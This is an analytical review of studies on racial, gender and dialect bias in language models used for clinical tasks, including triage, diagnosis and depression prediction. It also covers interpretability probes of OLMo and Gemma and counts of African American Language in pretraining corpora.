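Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tried to separate the effect of a user's stated identity from that of dialect. They asked two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" in standard English. In others the user gave no description but wrote the instruction in AAL. Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher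 for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were White. When dialect replaced the statement, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

The paper calls this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past the model's safety training, but its own counts suggest a simpler explanation for the AAL result. Only 38 of the 1,743 "refusals" were on policy grounds. Nearly all were evasive replies, such as requests for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 of the evasive replies to users who said they were Black, 116 to users who wrote in AAL, and 95 to users who wrote in standard English and said nothing about themselves. AAL did not lower the number below that baseline, although Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, lowered it to 16. The difference between the first two groups came from the statement of identity, which raised the number, perhaps because the irrelevant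 remark about being a sales executive made the request confusing, though that cannot explain why the number was so high for Black users in particular. The AAL was also a single sentence of instruction that the researchers had drafted with a language model's help, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Gemma treats people who write in AAL throughout.

### Patients in their own words

Researchers can use text from real people instead of invented dialect. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 chatbot conversations from 1,396 people. They placed each conversation before a new question, such as whether a symptom called for medical attention, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A doctor had confirmed that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on who was asking. With Meta's 70-billion-parameter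 Llama 3, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users on just under half of the 102 medical questions. Chance alone would produce about five such differences.

Averaged over all the questions, both Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were somewhat more likely to advise most non-White groups to seek care, and less likely to advise older people to. Qwen3 was also less likely to send non-binary users than men to a doctor. These average effects are small, within about 0.1 in log odds in the published charts, which would move a probability of 50% by two or three points. The researchers had also picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small effect is most likely to show.

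The design cannot separate a person's style from the subject of the earlier conversation, and some users may have stated who they were. We also can't learn much about AAL from the results for Black users, because the great majority of the Black participants came from Africa.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) measures whether the diagnosis is right, which has more direct clinical importance. The researchers took 1,000 questions from American medical licensing exams and had a Gemini model retell each patient's story in three ways. The first sounded like a doctor's notes. In the second, the patient spoke of money and work, and in the third, the patient spoke of family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. Three physicians checked 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts. Twelve open models then answered the questions, and all twelve did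 worse when the patient did not sound like a doctor. Their average accuracy was 63.5% with the first version, 54.6% with the second and 53.1% with the third.

One case was a man with frontotemporal dementia. The clinical version contained the phrase "no hallucinations", while in the third version the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most models gave the correct diagnosis for the clinical version. For the third version, they mostly chose Lewy body dementia, of which visual hallucinations are a typical sign, as if the patient had reported seeing spirits.

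The comparison is less controlled than a swap of one word, because the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical one, they were in the first person, and the Gemini model wrote them at a higher randomness setting. Singh and colleagues tested whether several of these differences explained the gap. The gap was the same for shorter and longer retellings, and a gap of 6.8 points remained in 84 cases where the original exam text happened to follow the patient's story word for word. They still describe the result as sensitivity to these particular retellings, which is fair, since no one from the communities concerned judged whether the voices were realistic.

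### When several models decide together

Some developers now have several copies of a model debate a case as a team before deciding. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether debate removes bias. They took 120 real emergency cases from an American hospital database and changed only the patient's stated race. Teams of five identical models then assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers tested five model families and four debate arrangements, such as a chain in which each model reads only the previous model's answer.

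The average decision was more urgent for the Black version of the patient in all 20 combinations, and this direction never reversed across three repeat runs of each. The gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. The largest gap is equivalent to moving about seven patients in every hundred by one level. The direction of the gap is better supported than the paper's claim that every model has an arrangement that amplifies its bias, because with 120 cases, some of the increases, such as one from 0.044 to 0.047, are too small to be meaningful.

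More urgent care for Black patients can cause harm, though it may seem welcome given the history of undertreatment. Emergency departments have limited staff, and unnecessary tests carry risks. The models were about equally accurate for both groups, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

Wang and colleagues argue that auditing each model separately cannot certify a team. Among other evidence, they cite a bias in favour of men in medical imaging decisions, which appeared during the debate in one arrangement but was gone by the final decision. That bias did no harm if only the final decision is used, but it could if a doctor reads the debate or another program acts on it. The stronger reason to test the whole system is that the racial gap changed between the separate answers and the team's decision, and the change differed from model to model.

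### What the answers cannot tell an auditor

A counterfactual test covers only the groups and wordings that the auditor has thought of. A test of stated race, for example, would not have uncovered the error about phantoms and spirits. Results also go out of date as suppliers replace their models. When McCalla and colleagues wanted to rerun part of their study, the two Claude versions they had used were no longer available, and all the models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier. A hospital would have to repeat the tests whenever its supplier changed the model.

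Answers alone also leave the cause of a bias uncertain. McCalla and colleagues write that their design cannot reveal why a model responded to a change in the patient's description. They suggest that the corpus may reflect past patterns of diagnosis, or that the people who rate answers in post-training may reward stereotypes, but their data fit either explanation. Hofmann and colleagues suspect web text that mocks AAL, together with filters and post-training that target only open racism. They did not search any corpus for such text, but they had some evidence about post-training because OpenAI then offered both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the latter of which had been trained on human ratings. GPT-3.5's stereotypes about people described as Black were weaker and more favourable than GPT-3's, while those triggered by dialect had not changed significantly. An auditor can therefore learn something about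 a training stage from answers alone, but only if the developer provides a version from before that stage.

Even tests that don't need the training corpus may need information that a closed model doesn't provide. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models are prejudiced against AAL because it is unfamiliar to them by measuring the models' perplexity on AAL text. Larger models predicted the dialect better but showed stronger prejudice, which counts against that explanation. GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, had to be left out of this analysis because OpenAI's interface did not allow the researchers to calculate perplexity, so the question stayed open for that model. Kearney and colleagues also relied on word probabilities, which they could read because they used models with public weights.

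Defenders of output testing can reply that a hospital does not need to know the cause of a bias. It can refuse to buy a biased tool, or correct it by trial and error and test it again. Singh and colleagues corrected models this way by having each one rewrite the patient's story as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary. For the eleven models that could follow the procedure, this cut the gap from 9.8 points to 4.7 and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. Nobody had to know which training text had made the models misread patients. However, about a third of the rewritten patient stories stated an age that the patient had not given. In the triage study, too, removing race from the case before any model read it eliminated the gap, with little change in accuracy. Wang and colleagues prefer to show each member of the team a different version of the patient, but the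 reduction of up to 94% they report for this method is in disagreement inside the team. The final decision could not differ by race under either method.

These repairs seriously weaken the claim that no audit is adequate without the corpus, but they do not quite refute it, because both come from experiments and nobody has shown that they last in a working clinic. Trial and error also failed often. Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap in the exam study, and telling the triage models to correct their own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. A hospital can delete a race label, but removing a patient's dialect would mean rewriting what the patient said. Rejecting the tool helps only if a fairer one is for sale, and all twelve models in the exam study had the same weakness. If there is no fairer tool, a developer has to train a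 better model and will need to know what to change.

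## Predicting depression from the language of Black and White Americans

Training a model on text from the patients it serves badly may not make it fairer. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small scale in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. They trained separate models on the Facebook posts of Black and White Americans, and neither model could predict depression well in Black participants. The study's main models used no large pretrained language model, so the results also bear on whether a disparity between groups has to come from pretraining text.

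### The participants and their posts

Rai and colleagues recruited Black and White English speakers in the United States through the survey company Qualtrics. Participants shared their Facebook status updates and filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on how often a person has recently had each of nine symptoms of depression, scored from 0 to 27. The team excluded anyone whose posts totaled fewer than 300 words, then matched the groups on age and gender. That left 868 people, half Black and half White. About three quarters were women, and the average score was 7.4, which counts as mild. The median White participant had written about 14,300 words and the median Black participant about 12,600.

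The study compared people by race and did not measure dialect. Presumably only some of the Black participants wrote in AAL, so the findings are not specifically about AAL.

Earlier research had found that depressed people say "I", "me" and "my" more often, perhaps because depression turns their attention inwards. The sample as a whole showed the same pattern, but use of these words rose with the severity of depression only among White participants. Black participants used them more overall, and about equally often at every level of severity. A screening tool that relied on these words would therefore tend to give Black users higher scores without identifying which of them were depressed.

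Five of the 23 topics expressing negative emotion, including self-criticism and worthlessness, showed the same pattern. For the other 18, the link with depression did not differ significantly by race, which is a reason not to conclude that Black participants' posts contained no signs of depression.

### Training on one group and testing on the other

The prediction models were ridge regressions, which add up weighted features of a person's writing:

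predicted score = b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is how much the person uses feature j, and training chooses the weights b to bring the predictions close to the questionnaire scores. A penalty on large weights reduces the model's reliance on coincidences. The features were words and phrases of up to three words, 102 categories from a word-counting program called LIWC, and 2,000 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to occur together. A second version used BERT's internal representations of the posts instead. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported severity in people who were not in the training data.

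| Features | Trained on | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, categories and topics | White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words, categories and topics | Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT | White participants | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT | Black participants | 0.161 | 0.058 |

With the simple features, the model trained on White participants accounted for about 15% of the variation in severity among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants. The choice of training group does not fully explain this gap, because the predictions of the model trained on Black participants had a correlation of only 0.126 with severity among Black participants. That model had still learned something about depression, since the correlation was 0.204 among White participants.

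BERT gave lower correlations than the simple features throughout, but the gap was nearly the same size. For the models trained on White participants, the correlation fell by 0.26 between the two test groups with simple features and by 0.24 with BERT. The gap therefore does not depend on the text BERT learned from. The simple features also rely partly on outside text, since the 2,000 topics came from an earlier collection of Facebook posts. But counting pronouns requires no corpus, and the pronoun result also differs by race.

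BERT shows no extra disparity that an auditor could attribute to its pretraining text. That text could still contribute to BERT's gap, because two gaps of similar size can have different causes.

### Wang's two objections

In *Large language models for depression prediction*, a letter to the journal, Wang (2024) asked why the models trained on Black participants did better on White participants, since models usually do best on the kind of text they were trained on. Wang argued that this result and missing details, such as the size of the test sets, cast doubt on the study.

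The difference between the correlations of 0.204 and 0.126 may be due to chance. The published p-values match test groups of about 434 people, half the sample, and in groups of that size the difference is not significant (p is about 0.24). The drop from 0.392 to 0.132 is far too large to be due to chance.

Even if the difference is real, it is fairly easy to explain. Suppose a single marker of depression correlated with severity at 0.4 in White people and 0.1 in Black people. A regression trained on either group would give the marker a positive weight, and the size of that weight doesn't affect the correlation between predicted and actual severity, so both models would score 0.4 on White people and 0.1 on Black people. With thousands of features, a model trained on the group with the weaker signal would also estimate its weights less accurately and score below 0.4 on White people, as happened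 here. On this explanation, the predictions for Black participants are poor because their posts are only weakly related to their questionnaire scores, and changing the training group would not fix that.

Wang also objects to the team's use of a small version of BERT without fine-tuning it for the task, and this objection is harder to answer. Wang considers it premature to suggest, as Rai and colleagues did, that depression "may not manifest in language for Black individuals" before anyone has tried stronger methods. There may be plenty of room for improvement. Tang, Jin and colleagues pooled 67 studies that predicted depression from social media and report a typical correlation of about 0.80, although differences in data make the comparison a rough one.

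### Why the signal might be weaker

A shortage of data could explain the weaker results for Black participants, since 434 people is a small group for learning thousands of weights, but the White group was no larger. More data would help Black participants in particular only if they expressed depression in more varied ways, which a model would need more examples to learn. Rai told PhillyVoice (2024) that "the problem of underperformance is not limited to collecting more data".

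Black participants may also have written less about their distress on Facebook. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, points out that posts are public, that many people feel shame about mental illness, and that racism may give Black users more reason to keep it private. Text messages or therapy sessions might contain signs of depression that status updates do not. Sharath Guntuku, the study's senior author, suggested similar possible explanations in an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, but said the team did not know the exact reason.

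Another possibility is that Black participants used different words for depression. But the model trained on Black participants could use any common word or phrase, so it should have found a vocabulary that many of them shared. It could easily miss expressions that are rare or whose meaning depends on context. De Freitas suggests that newer language models might handle these better. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and newer models were probably trained on more text by Black writers. The suggestion could be right even if pretraining did not create the gap, because a model that interpreted the posts better might detect signs that word counts miss.

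The correlation could be weaker among Black participants because the PHQ-9 questionnaire measures their depression less accurately. Random error weakens a measure's correlations with other variables, which are proportional to the square root of its reliability (the share of the variation in scores that is not error). For this to explain the whole drop from 0.392 to 0.132, the PHQ-9 would have to be only (0.132/0.392)², or about a ninth, as reliable among Black participants as among White participants. Rai and colleagues cite two studies, one of American students and one of adults, in which the PHQ-9 worked equivalently across racial groups. A ninefold difference in reliability is therefore very unlikely, though a smaller one could have contributed to the drop.

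Some signs of depression may not be in the words. A person may speak slowly or in a flat tone, which a written post will not show. Testing this would require recordings of speech along with the text.

### Interviews, and a ranking that reversed

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) studied interviews instead of public posts, but they also used only the words. The 189 interviews came from the DAIC-WOZ collection, in which an animated character controlled by a person asks participants about their lives. They fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT adapted to mental-health text, on these interviews and compared it with OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o-mini, which they only prompted. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of depressed people a model detects and the share of other people it correctly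 clears. Guessing gives 0.50.

Mental-RoBERTa scored 0.75 for White participants, 0.71 for African Americans and 0.50 for Hispanic participants. When GPT-4o-mini received one labelled interview as an example, it scored 0.66, 0.84 and 0.69 for the same groups. The group with the best results changed with the model, although the transcripts and questionnaire scores were the same. If this change is real, the questionnaire scores cannot be the only cause of the disparities, and the models or how the team used them must also contribute.

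Only nine African American and three Hispanic participants were depressed, which is too few to settle that. Mental-RoBERTa detected none of the three depressed Hispanic participants, but a model that detects half of all depressed Hispanic people would also miss all three one time in eight. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini's differences between groups were statistically significant, but the test compared 20 repeat runs on the same people. It shows that the differences were not due to randomness in the model's answers, and is little evidence of how the model would assess other patients.

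Junias and colleagues also tried to make Mental-RoBERTa fairer by changing its fine-tuning objective. One method penalised the model's errors on whichever group currently had the worst results. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.78 for Hispanic participants but fell to 0.65 for White participants. A second method penalised differences between groups and was almost perfectly fair on the paper's main measure, which compares only the share of depressed people the model detects in each group. It achieved this by labelling nearly everyone depressed, including about 84% of the people without depression, as the published averages imply.

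The DAIC-WOZ interviews have a fault that can let a model score well without learning much about how depressed people talk. *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper named after the collection, found that models given the interviewer's side of the conversation learn to focus on the part where the interviewer asks certain questions about the past. Junias and colleagues gave Mental-RoBERTa both questions and answers, so the fault may have affected their results. The problem may be widespread, since five of the ten studies listed in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of depression screening, used this collection or its extended version.

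### English, Spanish and Dutch

Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) compared languages, ages and genders in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*. People with a history of depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam recorded themselves talking about something they looked forward to in the coming week. Software transcribed the recordings, which averaged only about 30 words. Seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, turned the transcripts into numbers, and a small classifier used these to separate people with high and low depression scores.

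The researchers balanced the recordings by severity, age and gender so that any remaining disparity would more likely come from the language models. They attribute several disparities to pretraining text. MentalBERT, which was trained on Reddit posts, had an accuracy gap of about 20 percentage points between men and women, which they connect with Reddit's mostly male users. They also write that the models generally did better in English, probably because English training text is richer.

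The study's figures only weakly support the claim about English. When the team balanced the data only by severity, six of the seven models did better in Spanish than in English, including GPT-2, whose training text was mostly English. When they also balanced age and gender, three models did better in English, three did better in Spanish, and one tied. Each experiment used 208 recordings and held back 15%, or about 31, for testing. With so few test recordings, a result of 62% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so many of the differences could be noise. The English and Spanish recordings also came from different cities and different patients, and perhaps had different rates of transcription error. The team did not analyse ethnicity because balancing for it would have left too little data.

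### What a corpus audit could add

BERT's pretraining text may contain little writing by Black Americans, but the results from the word-count models make it too early to blame the gap on that. Auditors of any model trained on clinical data could likewise start by training a simple word-count model on the same patients' data, which takes little computation. If the simple model has the same gap, the auditor should first examine the patients' text and the clinical scores. If only the language model has the gap, its pretraining corpus and post-training become more likely sources.

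The corpus would be more useful for testing De Freitas's suggestion. An auditor could estimate how much text by Black writers several fully open models were trained on, and check whether the models trained on more of it predicted depression better in Black participants. Confirming such a link would still take a retraining experiment. If the models trained on more of it did no better, the auditor would have a reason to look at how people use Facebook, or at signs outside the text such as tone of voice.

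Any of this would require posts or recordings linked to depression scores, and those are harder to publish than web text. Rai and colleagues have released average language measures for each depression score, which is enough to check the pronoun result but not to train another model. Perez-Toro and colleagues will consider requests for their recordings, subject to ethical approval.

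## Finding patient sex and race inside the OLMo model

An auditor who has a model's weights can change the sex or race that the model has inferred for a patient without editing the patient's notes. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo and three other models. They wanted to know where in a model this information is located, and whether changing it there would change a clinical judgement.

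They began with a test that Zack and colleagues had given GPT-4. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, the assistant version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, to write 1,000 short case descriptions, or vignettes, for each of several diseases. Women made up 94% of its invented patients with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. In American studies, women make up about 76% and 64% of patients with these diseases.

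### Patching the multiple sclerosis vignette

OLMo processes a prompt in 32 layers. In each layer, a component called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds to each token's internal state. Earlier research suggests that MLPs attach meaning to words, so the team looked for the patient's sex in the numbers the MLPs produce, called activations.

The researchers first gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for the word "Male". They then gave it the vignette prompt, which asked for a patient with multiple sclerosis and did not mention a sex. They replaced the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones from the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for each layer and token to find where the replacement had the most effect.

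To measure the effect, they told the model to start its answer with "Gender:" and read off the probability of "Male" as the next token. If p is that probability without patching and p* is the probability with it, then

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

If "Male" has a probability of 0.06 before patching and 0.53 after, the probability has risen by 0.47 out of a possible 0.94, so the score is 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the patch made "Male" certain, and a negative score would mean that it made "Male" less likely.

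The score, averaged over six diseases for which OLMo invented too many female patients, peaked at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. For multiple sclerosis, that token is the end of the word "sclerosis". The saved activations had little effect there at their original strength, but when the team multiplied them by two or more, every vignette for multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis had a male patient.

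In one published example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, 42, became Mr. John Smith, 45. Both had high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and multiple sclerosis. The paper describes the patient's other attributes as unaltered, but the age changed, and the second vignette gave a birthplace where the first had given the patient's race as White. The model generates text partly at random, so two unpatched vignettes might differ just as much.

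Activations from "prostate", in a prompt about prostate cancer, made every patient male, just as those from "Male" had. Activations from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 100%. The "prostate" activations also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. OLMo therefore seems to represent sex in much the same way inside and outside medicine.

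The other models gave similar results for multiple sclerosis:

| Model | Layer patched | Men before patching | Men after scaled patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 18 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 2% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 39 | 10% | 96% |

The best layer was near the middle in both OLMo models but close to the start in Llama, so an auditor would have to search each model separately, including any model a hospital has bought.

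These edits flip the model's biases, as Ai2 says, but do not remove them. About 24% of real patients with multiple sclerosis are men, so a model that generates only male patients is further from that rate than one that generates 6% men. With unscaled activations, Llama produced 23% men, but the team was not trying to match real rates.

### Race was harder to change

OLMo's vignettes also skewed race, making 69% of sarcoidosis patients Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients Asian. The real shares are about 38% and 21%, according to the American studies that Ahsan and colleagues cite. The team tried to change these patients' race by the same method, and patching had an effect on several tokens, at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20. Patching one layer generally did less than it had for sex, so the team also patched up to 11 neighbouring layers together, about a third of the model. This worked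 better on average, and they concluded that information about race is more dispersed than information about sex.

The results varied erratically with the target race and the layers patched. Patching layer 4 alone made 98% of hepatitis B patients Hispanic, but no setting made more than 61% of them White. When the target was Black, patching layer 4 alone produced 72% Black patients, and also patching the layers on either side cut this to 8%. If race were simply spread over several layers, patching more of them should have helped. The added activations may have disrupted the model in some way, so the difficulty of changing race could partly be due to the method.

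### The risk of depression in 1,000 hospital summaries

The team also tested the model's judgements about real patients, because inventing patients is not a clinical task. They took 1,000 summaries of women's hospital stays at a Boston medical center. All the women had anxiety, and none of the summaries contained the word "depression". The team asked OLMo-7B-Instruct whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the comparison by sex, they first replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient".

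They then assigned each patient a sex or race by patching. Because a summary mentions many conditions, they patched the model's whole internal state at the last token of the prompt rather than at the name of a disease. They did this at layer 18 for sex and layer 20 for race, and doubled the activations. When asked to state the patient's sex, the model named the assigned one about 95% of the time. When asked for race, it did so about 78% of the time. None of the remaining answers named the opposite sex or, in the comparison of Black and White patients, the other race.

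The model classified patients as at risk 3.5 percentage points more often when they were patched as female than as male, and 8.25 points more often when they were patched as Black than as White. Both figures are averages over four wordings of the question. The racial difference in particular depended heavily on the wording, with a spread of 5.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the sex difference.

Some of this may not be bias. The paper cites evidence that doctors diagnose depression more often in women and in Black adults, and a model might reasonably give some weight to a real difference in rates. But a summary of a hospital stay contains much better evidence about a patient than group averages do, so an eight-point difference on identical summaries would be hard to justify.

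An auditor could have found these differences without the weights. When the prompt stated the patient's sex or race, the gaps were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race, in the same directions as under patching. Ahsan and colleagues argue that patching may reveal implicit biases that a model does not show when the prompt names a group. The larger racial gap under patching might be an example, but the stated-race test used only one wording, and its result is within the spread of the patched results. Doubling the activations may also have exaggerated the effect.

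The team also tested whether the assigned group affected diagnosis. The correct answer's average position in OLMo's list of possible diagnoses differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 between Black and White patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each came from a single teaching case.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching shows that a place in the model matters, but not what else the activations there represent. Two members of the team tried to find out with a sparse autoencoder. This separate network learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a list of thousands of features, called latents, and to rebuild the original state from the list. Nearly all the latents are zero for any given token, so researchers can often work out what an active one represents.

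In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used existing autoencoders for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and trained a simple classifier to predict from the autoencoders' latents whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

The public descriptions of the latents were often useless for this purpose because they were based on general text. One latent was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. The researchers had a Llama model write new descriptions based on clinical text.

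In both models, the most informative latent responded to the term "African-American". It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. On its own, it predicted race modestly well. If it were applied to two summaries, one for a Black patient and one for a White patient, it would be more active on the Black patient's 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% by chance.

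Ahsan and Wallace then artificially raised this latent while the models read 500 summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a latent for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason, so a doctor who read them would not have known that race had affected the answers.

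These numbers overstate the effect of ordinary racial bias. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on a separate set of summaries. The latent also responds to prison and gunshot wounds, so raising it may have brought in those associations directly, although the researchers describe the intervention as changing only the patient's race. It is troubling in itself that the model links prison and gunshot wounds with Black patients, but this does not show that adding the word "Black" to a patient's notes would have a similar effect.

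Removing the latent worked fairly well when the models invented patients. The table shows the share of these patients who were Black, and compares removing the latent with telling the models to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
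| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the latents related to race did little on more realistic tasks. The researchers asked the models whether real patients were at risk of these three conditions, and whether patients in written cases should receive pain medication. Each prompt gave the patient's race as Black or White. Before any latents were removed, all five comparisons showed a significant racial difference. The largest, for fibroids, was 0.51 in log odds, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 62%. Removing all the race-related latents, seven in one model and nine in the other, reduced the gap by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure, and not at all in the other three comparisons. Removing them from five layers at once was no better. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five comparisons,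 though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes. If so, removing every trace of race might also remove medical information that the model needs. For now, changing the prompt works better for these tasks than editing the model's internal state.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026) had more success, but on an easier problem. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, they asked three open-weight models to guess patients' race from clues in clinical notes, such as the need for an interpreter. Llama 3.1 labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers found individual MLP units associated with "Asian" and reversed their effect, after which Llama correctly answered about 80% of the cases it had got wrong. Suppressing the answer "Asian" would correct these errors even if it also made the model mislabel Asian patients.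 The researchers did not test whether the same units affect diagnosis or treatment.

### What the corpus would add

None of this research used a training corpus. Wallace had said that the team needed access to weights, and the published paper repeats the main experiments on Llama and Gemma, whose corpora are not public. The later study did not use OLMo. Ahsan also told Ai2 that the OLMo family let a university team with limited computing power check its findings at several model sizes. That advantage also depends on access to the weights.

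Ai2 says that Olmo "turns evaluation into explanation". The patching experiments partly do this, by showing which part of the model encodes a patient's sex and that changing it changes the answer. They do not explain why OLMo associates multiple sclerosis with women so strongly. Medical papers in the corpus might mention women more often than the real rates warrant, or post-training might have taught the model to describe the most typical patient, and the activations at layer 18 would look much the same in either case.

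Researchers who have access only to a model's weights sometimes still draw conclusions about its training data. In all three models they studied, Hu and colleagues found units associated with Native Americans that were also associated with words like "colonial", and they write that such associations persist despite differences in training data. The developers have not released that data, so outsiders can't tell how much it differs. All three corpora may contain many of the same web pages.

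With Dolma, OLMo's corpus, an auditor could count how often each of a few hundred diseases appears near words for women or for Black people. Patching would measure how strongly the model associates each disease with the same group. If the counts correlated with these associations, and predicted them better than real disease rates did, the corpus would be the likely source. The auditor could use OLMo's checkpoints and base model to see when the associations formed and whether post-training had strengthened them. If the counts and associations matched closely, researchers would also know which text to change in a retraining experiment.

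*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides a precedent outside medicine. It examined factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, in two OLMo models. The researchers tested whether a simple linear formula could turn the model's internal state for the first item into its state for the second. Such a formula was much more likely to work when the paired items appeared together often in Dolma. Above a certain average count, it nearly always worked well, even early in training. The researchers could reconstruct the batches of text in the order OLMo received them. For GPT-J, an older model trained on the Pile, they had no accurate record of the batches and could only count pairs in the whole corpus.

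*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to study how social themes in a small model's training text appear inside the model. It notes that bias research often fails to trace its findings back to pretraining data, but the model it studies is not a clinical one. Nobody appears to have linked OLMo's representations of patients' sex or race to counts in Dolma, although both have been public since February 2024.

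The missing link between latents and training documents also affects how a biased model can be repaired. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan suggests that users who find that a model is biased could retrain it on a new dataset. They can use a latent that responds to both "African-American" and "cocaine" to identify which association to weaken, but not which documents the model learned it from or how much text they would have to replace.

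## How much African American Language the corpora contain, and how models handle it

Many researchers suspect that language models handle African American Language (AAL) badly because their training text contains so little of it. Measuring how much it contains requires access to the text. *Data Caricatures* reports counts for 12 open corpora, including the Pile, used to train Pythia, and Dolma, used to train OLMo. By these counts, which are less reliable than they look, documents in AAL make up 0.08% of the Pile and 0.12% of Dolma.

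### Counting documents in AAL

The team could not read billions of documents, so they used a classifier that other researchers had built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with known locations. Those researchers had no tweets labelled by dialect, so they used census figures for the race and ethnicity of the people living where each tweet came from. The classifier therefore learned which words are more common in tweets from Black, Hispanic or White areas. For a new document, it gives the probabilities of four varieties: AAL, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English and a remaining category. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) had already used it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* to count dialects in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). Both teams counted a document as AAL if AAL was the most probable of the four, even if its probability was below one half.

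| Corpus | Documents | Share labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion (sampled) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 395 million | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion (sampled) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is a pool of lightly filtered web text that researchers use to test filters. FineWeb-Edu, which the team included as a baseline, keeps only pages that a classifier labels educational. The figure for the Pile covers only the parts without copyright restrictions.

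Two of the published shares do not match the published counts. The team found 684,099 documents in AAL in its sample of 176 million from RedPajama-v2, which is 0.39%, not the published 0.18%. For the main corpus behind OLMo 2, the published share is 0.02%, but the count implies 0.13%. The team may have averaged over files of unequal size. An auditor of OLMo 2 should redo the count before relying on it.

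### What native speakers found in the documents

The classifier was trained on tweets and relies on vocabulary, so it can mislabel a web page about rap music as AAL. To check how often its AAL labels were right, the team asked three native AAL speakers with backgrounds in linguistics to read 1,054 documents it had labelled AAL, drawn from versions of C4 with and without the block list.

| Classifier's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAL features |
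|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often than right in every probability band, and its error rate was highest in the top band. Many of the documents were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Such a list may consist almost entirely of words the classifier associates with Black areas, whereas a person writing in AAL also uses many words that all English speakers share. In C4, accepting only documents with a probability of at least 0.8, as researchers often do to get a cleaner sample, produces a worse one.

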